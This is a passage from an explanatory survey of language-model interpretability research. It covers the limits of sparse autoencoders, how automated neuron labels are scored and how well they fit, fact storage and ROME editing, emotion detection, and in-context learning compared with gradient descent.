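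In a more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and three other designs recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them for the most common features. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, so a researcher who checked only how well an autoencoder rebuilds its input would have missed these failures. The failures don't count against superposition, because Korznikov and colleagues had built it into the data. When the features were equally common, TopK succeeded, which shows that the directions could be recovered in that version and that the other designs were at fault.

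The artificial data gave each feature a single direction, which may be too simple for real models. Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week as a circle in two dimensions. Replacing the circular part with the one from another prompt changed the models' answers to questions about days. A standard autoencoder can represent the circle only in pieces. The circle could mean that some features need more than one direction, but it could also result from several correlated features sharing the same space.

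### Readable features in random networks

Researchers often judge an autoencoder by whether they can describe its features in words. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random parameters. A language model described each feature from sample texts, then used the description to judge which words had activated it. In many settings, especially with larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. The descriptions worked only about as well as chance when Heap and colleagues fed a trained model new random numbers each time a word occurred.

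The features from random copies were probably readable because a random network still treats the same word the same way each time. These features tended to respond to one word or a few, which makes them easy to describe. In the trained models, features from later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests that they were more abstract. Heap and colleagues suggest that text may already have a sparse structure that random layers preserve, or that random layers may add some sparse structure of their own. They found some evidence for both explanations.

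A readable feature isn't good evidence that the model learned it. Finding "sentiment" in a version of BERT with random parameters raises the same problem. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find only what is also in a random network, and in one case we know that they find more. Shi and colleagues describe a study of models trained on records of chess games, where researchers can check each feature against the board. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well single features identify facts about the board, autoencoders scored 0.48 on a trained model and 0.11 on a random one. But simple classifiers trained on the same activations scored 0.98. So the autoencoders found something that the chess model had learned, but missed much of the information in its activations.

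Another control restricts the autoencoder and leaves the language model unchanged. Korznikov and colleagues kept either the autoencoder's directions or the patterns that activate its entries at or near random values, and trained the rest. These autoencoders did nearly as well as fully trained ones on how well descriptions fitted their features (0.87 versus 0.90) and on identifying a concept from a single entry (0.69 versus 0.72). They did slightly better when researchers used entries to edit what the model knew (0.73 versus 0.72). High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has learned the right directions. But Shi and colleagues report that on a task about who gave what to whom, an autoencoder with random directions gave researchers much less control over the model's answers than trained ones did.

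*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (October 2026) reports another success with this kind of control. Its method matches formal mathematics in one proof language with its counterpart in another. It compares the autoencoder features of two passages and gives more weight to rare features, much as two documents that share an unusual word are more likely to be about the same thing. In tests on Gemma-2-9B, the method did better than every baseline at each layer and autoencoder size. When random directions replaced the learned ones, it did worse than a comparison of the raw activations on every task. Without the rarity weighting, the learned features did worse than the raw activations in 15 of 18 comparisons.

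### Simpler tools on practical tasks

An autoencoder that found the model's own concepts should make those concepts easier to detect. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. The usual tool for detecting a concept is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on the model's activations for labelled examples. Kantamneni and colleagues trained some probes on raw activations and others on the autoencoder entries that differed most between the two kinds of example.

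Kantamneni and colleagues then tested whether adding autoencoder probes to the ordinary methods improved results. For each task, they chose the method that did best on practice examples. With plenty of balanced data, they chose the autoencoder probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, but the average result on new examples got slightly worse. They had expected autoencoders to help more when examples were scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled, or when the new examples differed in kind from the old ones, but they found no consistent benefit in any of these conditions.

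Also in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data. Partly because of this, the team deprioritized basic research on autoencoders for the time being. *AxBench*, a benchmark from the same year, compared methods for steering two Gemma models and detecting concepts in them. Well-written prompts steered the models most reliably, simple statistical methods detected concepts best, and autoencoders lagged at both.

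These results are evidence against the claim that current autoencoders are the best practical tool, but not against the geometry. A linear probe works by finding a direction along which a property varies, so its success supports the idea that features have directions, though not the idea that there are more features than dimensions. A probe needs someone to name the concept and label examples, whereas an autoencoder might find a concept that nobody had thought of, a possibility none of these comparisons tested.

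The poor steering may come partly from choosing the wrong features. When researchers use labelled examples to select and describe autoencoder features, those features can steer a model nearly as well as LoRA fine-tuning on the same benchmark. This suggests the autoencoder already contained useful directions, but finding them took the labels that autoencoders were supposed to make unnecessary. Kantamneni and Engels still think it reasonable to work on better autoencoders, which they distinguish in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* from believing that autoencoders are already good.

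### Features that the model may not use

Even a correctly recovered direction may not affect what the model does. Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Hänni and colleagues that the activations of suitable one-layer networks with random parameters reveal whether any two input features are both present, although nobody trained the networks to compute this. A probe for "French and mentions a dog" could therefore succeed on a model that never uses the combination.

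Autoencoders have a related weakness, because their training loss favours reconstructing whatever varies most in the activations, even if it barely affects the model's output. In a comparison by Braun and colleagues, an ordinary autoencoder had 593 entries in a group around one highly variable direction. Replacing the model's values along that direction with values from other texts hardly affected its output, except at the first word. An autoencoder trained to preserve the model's output and later activations had only two entries in the same group.

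Conversely, a small part of the activations can have a large effect. In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues looked for directions along which small changes would make particular words more likely. For a typical concept, the 16 best directions accounted for 6 to 7% of the variance in its representation. They then asked a model to name something in a category and swapped this small part for the corresponding part of another concept. The other concept appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder instead. An autoencoder could reconstruct the remainder well and still lose the small part that most affects the answer, although this experiment did not test this.

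Researchers therefore have to intervene on a feature to find out whether the model uses it. Vetter and colleagues did this with persona features and found that most of them did not cause misalignment.

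## Verbal labels for neurons and the idea of stored facts

Vetter and colleagues chose which features to steer by reading short descriptions of them. Researchers often have a language model write such descriptions for single neurons and sparse autoencoder features. A label like "days of the week" applies a familiar concept to one part of a network and implies when that part should be active, so people can measure how well the label predicts its activity.

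### Scoring a label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, worked out a way to do this. They studied GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with the help of the much larger GPT-4. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe it, they ran 50,000 texts through the small model and picked the 20 that activated a neuron most strongly. GPT-4 read these texts along with the neuron's activation at each word, and wrote a short phrase to explain the pattern. GPT-4 then received only the phrase and some text, and guessed how active the neuron would be at each word. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the truth:

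*r* = average of (*a* − *ā*)(*g* − *ḡ*) / (*s*ₐ*s*_g)

Here *a* is the actual activation at a word and *g* is the guess. Their averages are *ā* and *ḡ*, and their standard deviations are *s*ₐ and *s*_g. A score of 1 means the guesses rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's activation, and 0 means they don't help predict it.

According to OpenAI's summary of the same title, GPT-4 labelled all 307,200 neurons, and over 1,000 labels scored 0.8 or more. The vast majority scored poorly, especially in later layers. This may be partly because no short phrase fits a neuron that responds to several unrelated things. When Bills and colleagues searched one layer for directions that were easy to label, the directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons.

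Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a random sample may contain no activations to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored labels on a mix of random passages and those that activate the neuron most strongly. This is sensible, but it favours labels that fit only the strongest activations.

Take an invented neuron with an activation of 10 at "2000", 4 at any price, and 0 at every other word. All its strongest examples contain "2000", so GPT-4 labels it "the year 2000". On a scoring set with five cases of "2000" and five ordinary words, every guess is right and *r* = 1. Now suppose that 1,000 words of ordinary text include "2000" once and 20 prices. The guesses are 10 for "2000" and 0 for everything else. The actual activations have a standard deviation of 0.642 and the guesses one of 0.316, and the average in the top line of the formula is 0.0991, so

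*r* = 0.0991 / (0.642 × 0.316) = 0.49.

The label is right about the strongest activation, but it misses 20 of the 21 words at which the neuron is active.

### Do the labels fit?

A label can also be too broad. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) imagine a neuron that is active only at "2000" but is labelled "year 2000 and 2001". If one passage in 1,000 mentions 2001, the chance that at least one of five random passages mentions it is 1 − 0.999⁵, or 0.5%. A test on five random passages would therefore nearly always give the label a perfect score, although one of the two years it names is wrong.

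Huang and colleagues checked 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that had scored at least 0.8 for both kinds of error. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that the label covers and put them into sentences, then checked whether the neuron was active. They also searched a large collection of text for phrases that activated the neuron and checked whether the label covered them. On average, the neuron was active for 64% of the phrases its label covered, and the label covered 50% of the phrases that activated the neuron. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active for "Wednesday" but not for "Thursday", and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

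These labels came from the best 0.6%, so the result is disappointing. They still did far better than labels paired with neurons at random, which almost never fitted. Some labels were also too vague to test properly, because they ruled out too little. More than 30% of all the labels contained the words "related to", and it isn't clear whether "pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or only what goes on a pizza.

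Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons have the effects that their labels suggest. Suppose a model correctly continues "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, giving it the value it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They ran tasks of this kind on numbers, verb tenses and capital cities, changing anything from 1% of a layer's neurons to all of them. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels changed the answer about as often as random ones. Neurons chosen by labels about numbers did somewhat better, and neurons whose activity closely followed the relevant words did much better still. The network therefore contained neurons that affected the answer, but the labels did not identify them reliably.

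OpenAI had not claimed that the labels would pass such a test. In its summary, it described them as accounts of a correlation and noted that a neuron active at full stops might help to capitalise the next word or to count sentences. Bills and colleagues had also devised an intervention score, replacing the neuron's activations with the guesses and measuring the change in the model's output, but it took a lot of compute, so they mostly used the correlation. Anyone who uses a label to decide which neuron to edit assumes more than the correlation supports.

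### Newer scores and their baselines

Many researchers now use cheaper ways to score labels. In detection, a language model reads a label and predicts which of several passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, some words in each passage are marked, and the model decides whether they fit the label. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that using detection and open models cuts the cost by a factor of about 150.

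*Sparse Transformer* (2026) used a form of detection to compare two kinds of language model. GPT-4o-mini labelled 100 random neurons and then used each label to sort 20 new passages by whether they activated the neuron. Half of them did, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. GPT-4o-mini sorted 86.6% of the passages correctly for a model designed to keep most of its neurons inactive. This was 43% better than for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well, which implies about 61% for the ordinary model.

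People can use good labels too. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read labels for features of a system that finds medical texts and predicted whether each feature would be active on a given passage. Their combined judgements were right for 27 of 30 passages. But the researchers drew the 30 features from the 60 with the best scores, so the typical label is probably worse.

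A score is of little use for choosing features if it changes whenever someone repeats the test. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same autoencoder features several times with different random examples. They measured how much of the variation came from lasting differences between features:

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

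For the method of Bills and colleagues, the reliability was −0.02 in one model and −0.05 in another, which is effectively zero, since estimates can fall slightly below zero by chance. For detection, it was 0.18 and 0.07. Rewording the labels made much less difference, so the unreliability came mainly from the choice of examples. Average scores stayed fairly steady, so a paper reporting only averages would not reveal the problem. But a researcher who picked the ten best-labelled features for an experiment would probably get a different ten with another sample.

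In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that simple rules could do well on these tests while ignoring the labels. In a large public set of fuzzing results for GPT-2, passages that activated a feature had 1.9 marked words on average, and passages that didn't had 3.6. A rule that only counted the marks, given how many the inactive passages had, was right 96.9% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the labels. The models don't seem to have been counting marks, because when Chen evened out the numbers and retested one of them, its accuracy hardly changed. Even so, a high score on such a test is weak evidence that a label is good.

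A fairer baseline is a label that belongs to a different feature. Chen took passages from web pages, cut them at random points so that their layout gave no clues, and had a commercial model guess the activity of 49 features from their labels. The average correlation was 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The right labels therefore help predict a feature's activity, but a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in that activity.

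*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey by Feldhus and Kopf (2025), concludes that most automated scores still measure only correlations, and calls for more tests of what the labelled parts do. The claim that neurons store facts needs such tests even more, because it is about where the model's answers come from.

### A memory of keys and values

Each layer of a typical language model has two main parts. One, called attention, brings in information from earlier words. The other, the feed-forward part, then processes the activations at each word separately. It multiplies them by one matrix, applies a function such as ReLU to each result, and multiplies by a second matrix. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva and colleagues pointed out that this calculation closely resembles looking something up in a memory:

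output = *f*(*x*·*k*₁)*v*₁ + *f*(*x*·*k*₂)*v*₂ + …

The list *x* contains the incoming activations. Each neuron has a key, *k*, which it compares with *x*, and a value, *v*, which it adds to the output in proportion to the match. If *x*·*k*₁ is 3 and *x*·*k*₂ is −1, ReLU turns these into 3 and 0, so the layer outputs three times the first value and none of the second. Computer scientists had already built artificial memories that work in almost the same way, but adjust the match strengths to add up to 1.

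The formula predicts nothing by itself, because it is equally true of a network with random parameters. Geva and colleagues added a testable conjecture that each key matches some pattern in the text and its value favours the words that tend to follow that pattern. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Geva and colleagues found keys that respond to patterns people can recognise, such as periods of time that end with the letter "a". Researchers still use the comparison, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) suggests that the units it identifies are nearly as easy to interpret as newer ones.

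Dai and colleagues (2022) made a bolder claim. They treated a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Canada, capital and Ottawa, and argued that a model stores each fact in two to five "knowledge neurons". To find them, they gradually raised one neuron's activation from zero to its usual value, *a*, and added up the effect on the probability of the right answer. If *P*(*z*) is that probability when the activation is *z*, and *P*′ is its rate of change, the neuron's score is

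*a* ∫₀¹ *P*′(γ*a*) dγ = *P*(*a*) − *P*(0)

where γ runs from 0 to 1. The right-hand side follows from basic calculus. It is just the amount by which the answer's probability falls when someone sets the neuron to zero.

Dai and colleagues then set the chosen neurons to zero, which made the right answer less likely. This was almost certain to happen on the prompts used in the search because of how they had chosen the neurons. The more informative result was that other words were largely unaffected, because zeroing the neurons could have disrupted the model's predictions in general.

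### Finding a fact and changing it

Meng and colleagues (2022) located facts using causal tracing, which involves damaging a model's input and testing which of the original activations bring back the answer when restored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the method with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". A model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, which fell to 0.001 after the researchers added random noise to the numbers representing "The Space Needle". They then ran the noisy prompt again with the original activations restored at one word and a few neighbouring layers. If "Seattle" became likely again, those activations must have contained information about the answer.

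From such tests, Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle of the model recall the fact at the last word of the subject, and that attention later copies it to the end of the prompt. They used this picture to design an editing method called ROME, which treats the second feed-forward matrix, *W*, as a memory and adds one new entry. The edited matrix is *W* + *uc*ᵀ, where *u* and *c* are two lists of numbers. If the neurons' activations are *z*, the layer now outputs

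*Wz* + (*c*·*z*)*u*

so a suitable *c* makes the change large for the chosen subject and small for most others. ROME works very well by the usual measure. In the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, a typical edit achieved 99% of the largest possible rise in the new answer's probability.

If a layer stores a fact, that layer should be the best place to change it. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. At layer 6, where people normally apply the editing method ROME to this model, the facts that causal tracing located most strongly were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit accounted for 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

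One reason for caution is that ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But they got similar results with other editing methods and when they measured success on paraphrased prompts. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and making the model give the right answer to a noisy prompt, as tracing does. Across all these versions, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

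Hase and colleagues defend tracing by distinguishing where a model carries information about a fact from where an intervention changes the answer most easily. Information builds up over many layers, so an edit in one layer may override what several others contribute. Similarly, a shopkeeper can change a price by sticking a new label over the old one, without knowing where head office keeps the price list. An edit can therefore succeed at a layer that never stored the fact, so its success is not evidence of where the fact was stored. They did not test this explanation, and they admit that it would be surprising, because later layers depend on getting the right information from earlier ones.

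Tracing was useful in one respect. It pointed to the last word of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other words. The memory picture led to an effective method, although the method may work for a reason that has little to do with memory.

### Knowledge or word patterns

Niu and colleagues applied the search for knowledge neurons to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Setting the plural neuron to zero made words such as "several" and "both" less likely, even though the search had not used those words. The grammar neurons were in the same layers as the supposed fact neurons, and the search narrowed them down about as well. So the method finds neurons for many kinds of regularities, and finding neurons for a fact is not evidence of a special store of facts.

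The plural neuron's effects didn't quite match the rules of grammar either. Setting it to zero also made "scattered" less likely, though that word can describe something singular, as in "scattered rioting". "Scattered" more often comes before a plural, so this is what we would expect if the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together. Setting such neurons to zero also had limited influence, reversing the model's choice between a right and a wrong word in at most 5.2% of sentences. For facts, an earlier evaluation by Yao and colleagues found that editing knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

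ROME changes the answer far more reliably, so Niu and colleagues asked whether the model then treats the new statement as a fact. After one edit, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Across larger sets of such tests, ROME succeeded on the edited statement at least 96% of the time but did much worse on reversed statements and synonyms.

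Yao and colleagues had found a similar gap with questions closer to those a user might ask. If someone edits a model to say that Watts Humphrey studied at Harvard instead of Trinity College, the model should also say that he went to university in Boston instead of Dublin. Edited models answered consistently with the edit about 90% of the time when the question was reworded, but only about 50% of the time when it asked about a consequence like this. A developer correcting an outdated fact would need the model to get such consequences right too.

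Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward parts store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. Their results support the claim about knowledge, since a person who really believed that Canada had moved its capital to Rome would also accept the statement in reverse. The results are weaker evidence against comparing these parts to a memory. Changing the number under someone's name in a printed phone book does not create an entry under the new number, and a key-value memory has the same limitation. Anyone who took the comparison literally could have predicted that "Rome is the capital of" would still lead to "Italy", and that "tooth pain" might need its own entry. The problem came from the word "knowledge", which suggests that an edit will spread to everything that follows from it.

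The original conjecture about patterns and the words that follow them holds up fairly well in these tests. But it is incomplete because attention also helps produce the answer, and Niu and colleagues expect that better editing will require understanding both.

### Registering an emotion and naming it

Other researchers had reported "emotion neurons" and "emotion circuits" in language models, but their test texts contained words such as "devastated" and "furious". A neuron that responded only to those words would have looked the same as one that responded to the emotion. To tell the two apart, Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, borrowed a method from clinical psychology, where researchers have long used short scenes that evoke a feeling without naming it. One scene describes a kitchen table set for two, with one plate untouched and a photograph and a small urn across from it.

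Keeman wrote 96 of these scenes, covering eight emotions in three kinds of situation each, and 96 neutral ones. Keeman then ran them through six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and trained simple classifiers on the models' activations. Each classifier was scored by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen emotional scene above a randomly chosen neutral one, so guessing would give 0.5. Scores reached at least 0.999 for all six models, within the first 9 to 38% of their layers. The emotional scenes contain almost no emotion words, so classifiers that only detected such words should have done little better than guessing.

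The emotional scenes were also more vivid than the neutral ones, so a classifier could have used vividness to tell them apart. Keeman therefore wrote 24 equally detailed neutral scenes and ran an already trained classifier on them. It gave them an average probability of 4% of being emotional, compared with 99.9% for the emotional scenes.

Identifying the particular emotion was harder. On ordinary texts with emotion words, classifiers for the eight emotions scored 0.999 or 1.000. Without those words, the score fell to 0.933 in one of the smallest models and 0.989 in one of the largest. Keeman concludes that models have two separate processes, one that detects emotion in a text and another that identifies which emotion it is. Models with only pre-training did at least as well on the scenes as the versions trained to follow instructions, which fits the persona account's assumption that such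 representations form early.

Keeman compares the two processes to human emotion, where the brain can register that something matters before it identifies the feeling. The comparison provided a name for the result but did not predict it, since Keeman had not expected detection to be so accurate without emotion words. A kind of test text from clinical psychology was more useful than the name, because it could have shown the earlier claims to be wrong.

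The evidence against simple word-spotting is strong, though Keeman wrote all the scenes alone and no panel of readers checked them. The case for two separate processes is weaker, because a single process could be perfect at choosing between two answers and still make a few mistakes at the harder task of choosing between eight.

Keeman also copied activations from texts with emotion words into the processing of scenes without them. The paper defines success as a shift towards the source text's emotion. All 17 attempts succeeded when the text and scene had different emotions, and up to 87.5% succeeded when the emotions matched. Keeman takes this to mean that the copied activations conveyed only that something emotional was happening, which helped the model identify the scene's emotion. But the shifts towards the source text's emotion when the scene had a different one suggest that the activations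 carried a particular emotion.

Disabling parts of the network could show whether the two processes are separate. In one small model, removing the attention part of a single layer reduced accuracy at naming emotions by 91.7% on the scenes without emotion words. If the processes are separate, the model should still do well with that part disabled when asked only whether each scene is emotional.

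## Learning from examples in the prompt as gradient descent

In in-context learning, a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt while its parameters, also called weights, stay the same. For example, if the prompt contains the lines "cold → hot", "tall → short" and "early →", the model will usually continue with "late", although the prompt never mentions opposites. A memory with fixed keys and values doesn't by itself explain how a model learns a task that first appears in the prompt.

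Ordinary training changes the model's weights, mostly by some form of gradient descent. The procedure measures the model's error on some examples, calculates which way to move each weight to reduce that error, moves every weight a little that way, and repeats. Several research groups have proposed that in-context learning is also gradient descent, carried out in the activations instead of the weights. Unlike most analogies for language models, this one comes with an equation, which makes it easier to refute.

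### One step by hand

To show how this could work, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, used linear regression. The prompt contains *N* pairs of inputs and outputs, *x*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ, followed by a new input, *x*_query. The learner predicts each output as *w*·*x*, and its error is

*L*(*w*) = (1/2*N*) × sum of (*w*·*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

One step of gradient descent with step size η changes *w* to

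*w* − (η/*N*) × sum of (*w*·*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)*x*ᵢ

If *w* starts at zero, the new *w* is (η/*N*) times the sum of *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. The prediction for the new input is therefore

(η/*N*) × sum of *y*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ·*x*_query)

The attention part of a language model can compute this sum. Attention resembles the key-value memory, except that the keys and values come from earlier words in the prompt. In a simplified version called linear attention, the output for a query *q* is (*k*₁·*q*)*v*₁ + (*k*₂·*q*)*v*₂ + …. If the keys are the example inputs, the values are the example outputs and the query is the new input, this output equals the gradient-descent prediction, apart from the constant factor η/*N*.

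For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query 3 and a step size η of 0.4, the sum of *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ is 2 + 8 = 10 and η/*N* is 0.2. The weight therefore becomes 0.2 × 10 = 2, and the prediction is 2 × 3 = 6. Attention produces the same prediction without computing a weight. It multiplies each key by the query, which gives 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, so the output is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6.

Real language models rarely use linear attention. They usually use softmax, which converts the match strengths into positive numbers that add up to 1. The output is then a weighted average of the values. A weighted average of 2 and 4 can't be 6, so a later part of the network would have to rescale the output to get 6.

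This derivation supports the claim that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, could learn by gradient descent from its prompt. That is a how-possibly explanation, like Schelling's model of segregated cities. The claim that a small transformer trained on such problems does learn this way needs separate evidence, and so does the much bolder claim that a deployed language model learns this way when it reads an ordinary prompt.

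### Small transformers trained on regression

To test the claim about small transformers, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on a stream of regression problems. Each problem had a new random rule and ten examples, and training adjusted the layer only to reduce the error of its answer. The trained layer's predictions closely matched those of one gradient-descent step with the best step size. Its weights matched too. After correcting for scale, the researchers averaged the trained weights with the ones they had worked out by hand, and the resulting layer did just as well.

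A more demanding test used inputs from outside the training range. Gradient descent with a fixed step size makes a characteristic mistake on larger inputs. If the two examples had been (2, 4) and (4, 8), which follow the same rule as before, a step size of 0.4 would give a weight of 8 and a prediction of 24 for the query 3. There would be no particular reason to expect this mistake from a layer that had learned regression some other way, but the trained layer's error grew just as that of gradient descent did. The analogy therefore did better than a plain baseline here, and predicted failures as well as successes.

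There is also a theoretical reason to expect the match. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Ahn and colleagues that the best possible layer of this kind performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which rescales the inputs to suit the problems seen in training.

Deeper networks matched plain gradient descent less closely. Transformers with two or five layers generally did better than the same number of gradient descent steps. They matched a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step, but the five-layer match required tuning a step size and one other number for every layer. The match held on inputs outside the training range, so the extra numbers did more than fit noise. With these changes, however, "gradient descent" had become a looser description. Networks with softmax attention also resembled gradient descent, though less closely.

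The examples were also in an unusual format, with each *x* entering the network together with its *y*. In text, they come one after the other. When von Oswald and colleagues separated them, a two-layer network matched one step of gradient descent, apparently by using its first layer to join each *x* to its *y*.

From these results they proposed a general hypothesis about transformers that learn to predict sequences, and suggested that language models learn from their prompts through similar mechanisms. They acknowledged that their experiments covered only small networks and simple regression, and expected the account to explain a limited part of a complex process. The regression set-up deliberately removes the meaning of language, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, but a prompt about opposites depends almost entirely on that meaning.

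### The order of the examples

The sum in the derivation doesn't depend on the order of the examples. So if a language model's in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent, reordering the examples in its prompt shouldn't change its answers. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) uses this prediction to test the claim that the two are equivalent.

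The researchers gave LLaMA-7B eight news stories labelled by topic in the prompt, in ten different orders, and measured how much its next-word probabilities varied. They also fine-tuned the model on the same examples in each order, using gradient descent and two common variants, SGD and Adam. These variants can depend on order because they may process the data in small batches. In-context learning was much more sensitive to order than fine-tuning with any of the three methods. The results for Qwen-7B and GPT-J were similar.

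Shen and colleagues made other comparisons, which are harder to interpret. The model's ten most likely words with the examples in its prompt overlapped less with its top ten after fine-tuning than with its top ten when the same examples were in another order. Fine-tuning also needed far more data to match in-context learning. On the news stories, it reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and 69% with 512, and the latter was comparable to in-context learning with a few examples. But this fine-tuning went through the examples up to 200 times and changed either the whole model or one part of a layer. The hypothesis concerns a few steps of gradient descent on a small linear model that exists only in the activations, and those steps might have quite different effects. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search every part of the network for such a model.

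They also object that the hand-made weights would require more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices to be zero, while LLaMA's matrices are far less sparse. This objection is weaker than it looks, because von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out that only certain products of the matrices need to match. A better objection is that the constant η/*N* depends on the number of examples. If a layer has a fixed constant of 0.2 and its prompt lists (1, 2) and (2, 4) twice each, the weight becomes 4 and the prediction 12, although the repetition adds no information.

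### Gradient descent one example at a time

Supporters of the analogy can reply that some kinds of gradient descent do depend on order. Akyürek and colleagues described a transformer that updates after each example, and Shen and colleagues accept that this allows order effects. In language models, each word can draw only on the words before it, which also favours such a version. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, reports that researchers who added this restriction found that the construction becomes online gradient descent, which takes one example at a time. Its step size never shrinks, so it may never settle on the best answer.

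Suppose the examples conflict, as (1, 2) and (1, 4) do, and the step size is 0.5. After the first example the weight is 1, and after the second it is 1 + 0.5 × (4 − 1) = 2.5. In the opposite order, the weight is 2 after the first example and stays there after the second. Ordinary gradient descent with the same step size would give 1.5 in either order.

This reply is reasonable, but it gives up the prediction that order doesn't matter, so its supporters need a replacement. Online gradient descent implies one. In the example, the last output counts for half of its value and the one before it for a quarter. Someone could put a single wrong label at each position in a prompt in turn and check whether its influence falls off in this way. Shen and colleagues' results don't settle the matter, although LLaMA was also more sensitive to order than SGD and Adam.

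### An equivalence that holds for every prompt

A more recent defence starts from a mathematical identity. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that adding examples to a prompt has exactly the same effect on a layer's output as removing them and changing the layer's weights. Suppose that attention passes *a* to the feed-forward part when the examples are absent and *a* + *d* when they are present. If the first feed-forward matrix is *W*, replacing it with

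*W* + (*Wd*)*a*ᵀ/‖*a*‖²

gives the same result without the examples. With single numbers, if *W* = 3, *a* = 2 and *d* = 4, the layer computes 3 × 6 = 18 with the examples. Without them, a weight of 3 + (12 × 2)/4 = 9 also gives 9 × 2 = 18. The change has the same form as an edit made with ROME. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to a design modelled on Google's Gemma.

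The identity holds for a shopping list as well as for a set of examples, and for a network with random weights as well as for a trained one, so it doesn't prove that Gemma learns from its prompt by gradient descent. Dherin and colleagues also show that the changes in weights, added up word by word, have the form of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that any series of changes can take this form. For example, if a weight *w* rises by 6, we can choose the loss −6*w*, whose slope is −6, and a step of size 1 will raise *w* by 6. On its own, the description therefore only renames the effect of the prompt and doesn't rule anything out.

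The equivalent change in weights also depends on *a*, which varies with the query. Gradient descent produces the same new set of weights for all queries, like the weight of 2 in the worked example. To get one set for a whole prompt, Dherin and colleagues had to use an approximation fitted to many queries at once.

They tested this in small transformers that they trained on regression. As the number of examples grew, the equivalent weight changes reduced the error much as real fine-tuning did, and pointed in similar directions. The result could have turned out otherwise, so it strengthens the case for small trained transformers, but it doesn't make the claim about language models any stronger or weaker.

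### Surprising examples

Gradient descent also implies that examples the model already expects should change it little, because each example's effect is proportional to the model's error on it. Linguists can test this with pairs such as "gave her a book" and "gave a book to her". People who have just heard one form are more likely to use it, especially if it was unusual for the verb. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) found that rarer forms shift language models more too.

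In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) looked for the error inside three Llama models. They recorded activations while the models read sentences of one form, then added those activations while the models read other sentences. This moved the models towards the form in the recorded sentences. The activations also contained information about how surprising the form had been, and deliberately changing that information had the kind of effect that gradient descent would suggest. Without that change, however, activations from more surprising sentences did not have a larger effect. Either the models don't use this error signal, or they use it in a part of the computation that the added activations did not reproduce.

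Even a clear success would not have distinguished gradient descent from other sensible ways of learning from evidence, which also respond more to surprising examples. A newer analogy has the same problem. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) compare learning from scored answers in a prompt to a form of reinforcement learning. They say the match is exact only under simplifying conditions, then measure it in several language models. The models gave more attention to high-scoring answers and wrote more like them, but we would expect the same from a model that imitates whatever its prompt marks as good.

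### Bayesian inference

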